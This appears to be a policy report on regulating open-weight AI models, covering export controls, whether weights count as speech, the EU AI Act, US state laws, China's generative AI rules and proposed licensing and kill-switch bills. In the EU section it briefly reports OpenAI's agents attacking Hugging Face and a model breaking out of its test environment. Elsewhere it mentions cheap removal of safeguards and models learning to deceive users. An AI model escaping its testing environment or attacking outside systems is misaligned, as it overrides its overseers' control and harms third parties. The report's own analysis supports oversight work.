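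Congress has penalised the distributors of software, but not its users, before. The 2024 law on TikTok set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that distributed the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because the app could give the Chinese government data about Americans. That reason does not apply to an open-weight model running on American servers, because it need not send anything to China.

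The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, is another precedent. It stopped the company from selling or updating its software in the United States, but people who already had the software could legally keep using it. Most soon had to give it up anyway because antivirus software becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working indefinitely.

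Even a hosting ban would have to define which models it covers. Changing a single weight produces a different file, so a company could avoid a ban on only the original Kimi K3 by using a slightly altered copy. The House committees also describe how a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. If the ban covered every model derived from Kimi K3, a company might break the law without knowing where its supplier's model came from.

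A hosting ban would do little to prevent misuse, because it would mainly affect people who were not going to attack anyone. A hacker can run the model on a private machine or rent one abroad, and the attackers in the South Korean case would not have needed an American host. The ban makes sense if the aim is to keep American businesses from depending on Chinese technology or to protect American AI companies from cheap competition.

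Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also focuses on companies that provide access to models. It argues that these companies are often best placed to act and that lawmakers should abandon export controls. Such a company could watch for signs of hacking and close suspicious accounts while continuing to serve everyone else. Criminals would then have to run the model themselves, which is at least slower and more expensive.

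To enforce a ban on private possession, the police would need evidence from download records, informants or searches made for other reasons. In February 2025, Britain's government proposed a ban on one kind of model. Its Crime and Policing Bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an image generator made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. Such a model has no legitimate use, and the police may find it while investigating people for related crimes. Kimi K3 can write both shopping websites and cyberattacks, so banning possession of it would make criminals of many harmless people. A narrower law could require proof of intent, as New York does for gun files, but it would catch few people whom conspiracy and hacking laws don't already cover.

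### Where export controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Current law suggests where some of these chokepoints might be.

States could restrict open-weight models before they are published. American export rules generally don't cover published software, but the Commerce Department has made exceptions for some encryption and for files for making guns, and it could make another for model weights. That exception would apply to American developers such as Meta, but the strongest open-weight models come from China.

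Another is the computing power needed to train the next model. Reuters reported in November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, and one source said the new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it until 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both predictions are anonymous and were made when the rule was two weeks old. Chinese developers may manage with Huawei's chips, though Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training.

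Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of hosted American models, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to take effect sooner than limits on computing power, since developers use other models' answers mostly to refine a model they have already trained. Both measures would slow the arrival of new open-weight models for everyone, including the American companies that use them, but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

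### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing or holding weights would face a First Amendment challenge, and the outcome would depend largely on how judges classify weights. If weights are a functional object, like a padlock, the government needs little more than a sensible reason to ban them. If they are speech but the law targets what they do rather than what they express, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the government must have an important aim and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. If the law restricts speech for its content, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. The government must then have a compelling aim and use the least restrictive means of achieving it.

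Rozenshtein takes the functional view and treats weights mainly as instructions for a machine. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files, which denied protection to purely functional code, supports his view. A later Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" and to the protection of strict scrutiny, because they are made from human expression and model expressive activity, though it accepts that this is contestable.

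The difficulty with that claim is identifying who is speaking. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. If nobody holds the opinion, it is hard to describe the answer as one person communicating with another. But the article doesn't conclude that weights fall entirely outside the First Amendment. A developer who trains a model to argue for a political cause, for instance, can more plausibly claim to be expressing something than one who trains it to sort invoices.

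The First Amendment also protects listeners. A Chinese company operating abroad cannot rely on it, but in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign communist publications. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) it held that a state could not punish someone merely for keeping obscene material at home. If weights are speech, these cases would make a ban on private possession harder to defend than a ban on hosting. A possession ban could still be upheld, since the Court allowed states to ban possession of child pornography in 1990.

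*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove the case, and the court must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules because they lacked such protections.

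A licence to publish weights could meet these requirements if, for example, the law named the tests a model must pass and gave officials 60 days to run them. If officials failed to act in time, the developer could publish. This deadline would be risky for weights, because officials who missed it could not correct the mistake later. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would probably have failed these requirements, since it named no standard and set no deadline.

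In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They suggest that a licence could be modelled on how American agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs in stages and require nuclear operators to prevent accidents. All three systems put the burden on the company that makes the product or runs the plant.

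Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why a milder rule than a ban would not work. The recent Chinese releases might weaken its case. Xiaojian Li, who runs an AI safety company, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though it cannot remove all risk. A publisher could argue that the government should require this instead of a ban. The government would answer that a determined user can train the missing skills back in, and the outcome might depend on how much that costs.

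### Classifying AI research

Some proposals would control both powerful models and the knowledge needed to build them. If Congress treated certain training methods as it treats nuclear weapons design, those methods would be secret from the moment a researcher thought of them.

On Mark and Scher's analysis, a restriction on publishing training methods would be harder to defend than a licence for weights. A paper describing an algorithm is written for people to read, so it is much closer to ordinary speech than a file of weights is. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger, and few papers on training methods pose one, because using the methods still takes many chips.

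Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can already order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. This power applies only to people who seek a patent, and AI companies often keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

Secrecy would also come late for AI. In 1946 the government controlled nearly all American work on nuclear weapons. AI researchers, by contrast, have published their methods for years, and many of the people now extending those methods work in China, where an American secrecy law would not apply. Such a law could still slow the spread of the leading companies' new discoveries, but it would stop their researchers from checking one another's work, including work on safety.

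## Laws that bind the developer instead

By December 2026, no major government was known to require ordinary people to have a licence to keep or run an AI model. The European Union, China and several American states had passed laws on powerful AI, but those laws mostly regulate the companies that develop models or offer them to the public.

| Rules | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | When a private person would have to comply |
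|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The model's provider | Placing the model on the EU market | After releasing a model of their own, or one they had changed very heavily |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Only after using that much computing power themselves |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A similar computing threshold, plus $500 million in annual revenue | Practically never |
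| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Their own promise | Never |
| China's rules on generative AI | Service providers | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | After opening their model to the public |

### The European Union's rules for providers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters can reach that figure, so the definition includes many models that run on a laptop.

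Providers must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They have further duties if the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. It can argue to the Commission that the model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

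Such a threshold needs rules on what to count. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that developers must include the computing used to generate artificial training data, even data they later discard, but may leave out failed experiments. Their estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. That month, Ball and Ramakrishnan had raised both questions about what to count as examples of choices that governments might make differently, so that the law could cover a model in one place but not in another.

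Publishers of open-weight models can get a partial exemption. They need not prepare the technical documents or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must not charge for it. Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use the model.

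The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The largest Chinese model known in October 2026 was trained with about twice the threshold amount of computing power, so its developer would have to meet all the duties if it offered the model in Europe, even as a free download. But a fine would be hard to collect from a Chinese company with no staff or assets in Europe. If a foreign developer explicitly excludes European use, a European company that builds the model into a product becomes the provider instead, but a website that only hosts the file does not.

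### When somebody who changes a model becomes its provider

People who download a model often train it further. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become providers too only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to a passage quoted by PYMNTS.

As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that anyone who cannot find out how much computing the original model took can use a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

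Hobbyists will rarely get near either figure. An RTX 4090 gaming card performs at most about 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the lower figure and about 320 years to reach the higher one. Even above those figures, somebody who changes a model and keeps it at home has not placed it on the market.

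However, the computing test is a poor measure of danger. The House committees that studied Chinese models estimated that removing one model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. At $3 an hour, someone with $3,000 could rent an H100 chip for 1,000 hours, enough for at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations, or about a thousandth of the higher figure. So a person could publish a much more dangerous version of a model and stay far below the test's threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly raised the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

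### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

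The Commission's language became tougher after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

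Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore thought it did not cover the incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the EU's main AI law offers little protection against accidents during testing, when developers may know least about a model.

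In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups complain that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. As of early December, the Commission was not known to have fined any model provider.

A withdrawal order would affect users of a hosted model much as Anthropic's shutdown did in June. It would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

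The AI Act also regulates some users directly. Employers who use AI to recruit staff and banks that use it to judge creditworthiness will have duties from 2 December 2027, after an amending law delayed the start, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Some users will have to assess how their use of AI affects people's fundamental rights and report the results to the authorities, but they will not need a licence.

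The EU comes closest to operation control with a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who makes such images alone at home, since the AI Act generally excludes purely personal use. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Like Britain's proposed offence of possessing an image generator made for child abuse, the ban targets tools with almost no legitimate use.

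### American state laws and the White House accord

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on such a model before releasing it, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

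New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 also concerns frontier developers. In 2026 California added two laws on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 grew out of a proposal to let approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 grew out of a proposal to make AI auditors enrol with the state. Such a scheme would resemble a professional register for people who inspect AI, not those who run it.

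California's threshold was too high to cover any Chinese model known in October 2026, including the open-weight ones whose hacking abilities worried Congress.

The federal government relies mainly on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The president called the accord corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

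Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

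The companies and officials agreed on dates on 3 December, CNA reported. By the end of the year, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Each company hires its own auditor, who has some reason not to upset the client. Missing a date carries no legal penalty. The accord states that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

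### China regulates services for the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

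Officially this is a filing, but regulators test the service and can delay its launch, so it works much like a licence. They had cleared 346 services by March 2025. A national technical standard requires providers to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. Forbidden content includes incitement to overthrow the state as well as material that many other countries restrict, such as instructions for violence. A company that builds an app on a model already on file goes through a simpler registration.

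The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese engineer can therefore run a downloaded model at home without filing anything, though other laws still punish publishing forbidden content. The government is mainly concerned with what large numbers of people read, so the exemption makes sense. It would make less sense if the government mainly feared a lone user building a weapon.

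Chinese law requires online services to register users under their real identities, and providers of public AI services must act against users who break the law and report them. The state therefore gets much of the information it would get by licensing users.

### Bills to license developers

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing the most advanced models. Smith suggested conditions for such a licence, including secure computing facilities, safeguards against disloyal staff, safety tests during training and before release, and monitoring after release. Most of these resemble the conditions that American law places on laboratories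 holding dangerous pathogens.

The senators' next proposal would require testing instead of a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to take part before releasing a model. They would also have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives a minimum fine of $1 million a day for refusing.

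The bill tells the department to propose ways of managing an AI far more capable than people, including possible nationalisation, but it does not set a standard that a model must pass. The Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day the senators introduced it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

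WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several more proposals prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by members of both parties, would license the organisations that assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban companies from ever developing or deploying superintelligent AI.

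The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI systems to be able to shut those systems down. No developer can shut down a copy running on somebody else's computer, so the Act could in effect ban releasing advanced open-weight models unless Congress made an exception.

Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, says the negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in court. The same bill might stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Companies could then face a single federal rule in place of those state laws, and it could be either weak or backed by stronger powers.

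None of these bills was known to have become law by 4 December. Trump had said that existing powers were enough, which suggested he would veto new rules. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited by Uuk. That improves the prospects for regulation, but Congress would still need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

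### Developers or uses

The practical case for regulating developers is that there are so few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build the most advanced systems. They would regulate the company itself once it spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how it trains its models, and a high threshold spares small firms.

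Some supporters of regulating developers compare AI companies with banks. A medicine does not normally become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make its products risky. An AI company can likewise cause harm by letting someone steal a training method, or by using a model internally without ever releasing it.

The chief weakness of rules for developers is that they stop working once people have the model's weights. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio, predicts "pirate AI". The FCC once shut down an illegal radio station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. It looked for such stations with vehicles that could trace their signals, but this method would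 not work for AI.

He also warns that licences protect the companies that hold them. In his experience, broadcasters gradually got rid of the public duties attached to their licences and kept the protection from competitors. He wants a new agency to set standards for AI's effects, whoever supplies it. The FCC already regulates radio interference this way, and its limits apply even to a talking Elmo doll.

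Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on developers because rules on use apply to many more people. A Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions affecting access to jobs, loans or other services. Read literally, the bill might have required an impact assessment from an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't easily detect a fault that a model acquired in training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

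Rules on use work best for organisations that have something to lose, such as banks and hospitals. They add little against a criminal with a downloaded model, because hacking and fraud are already crimes.
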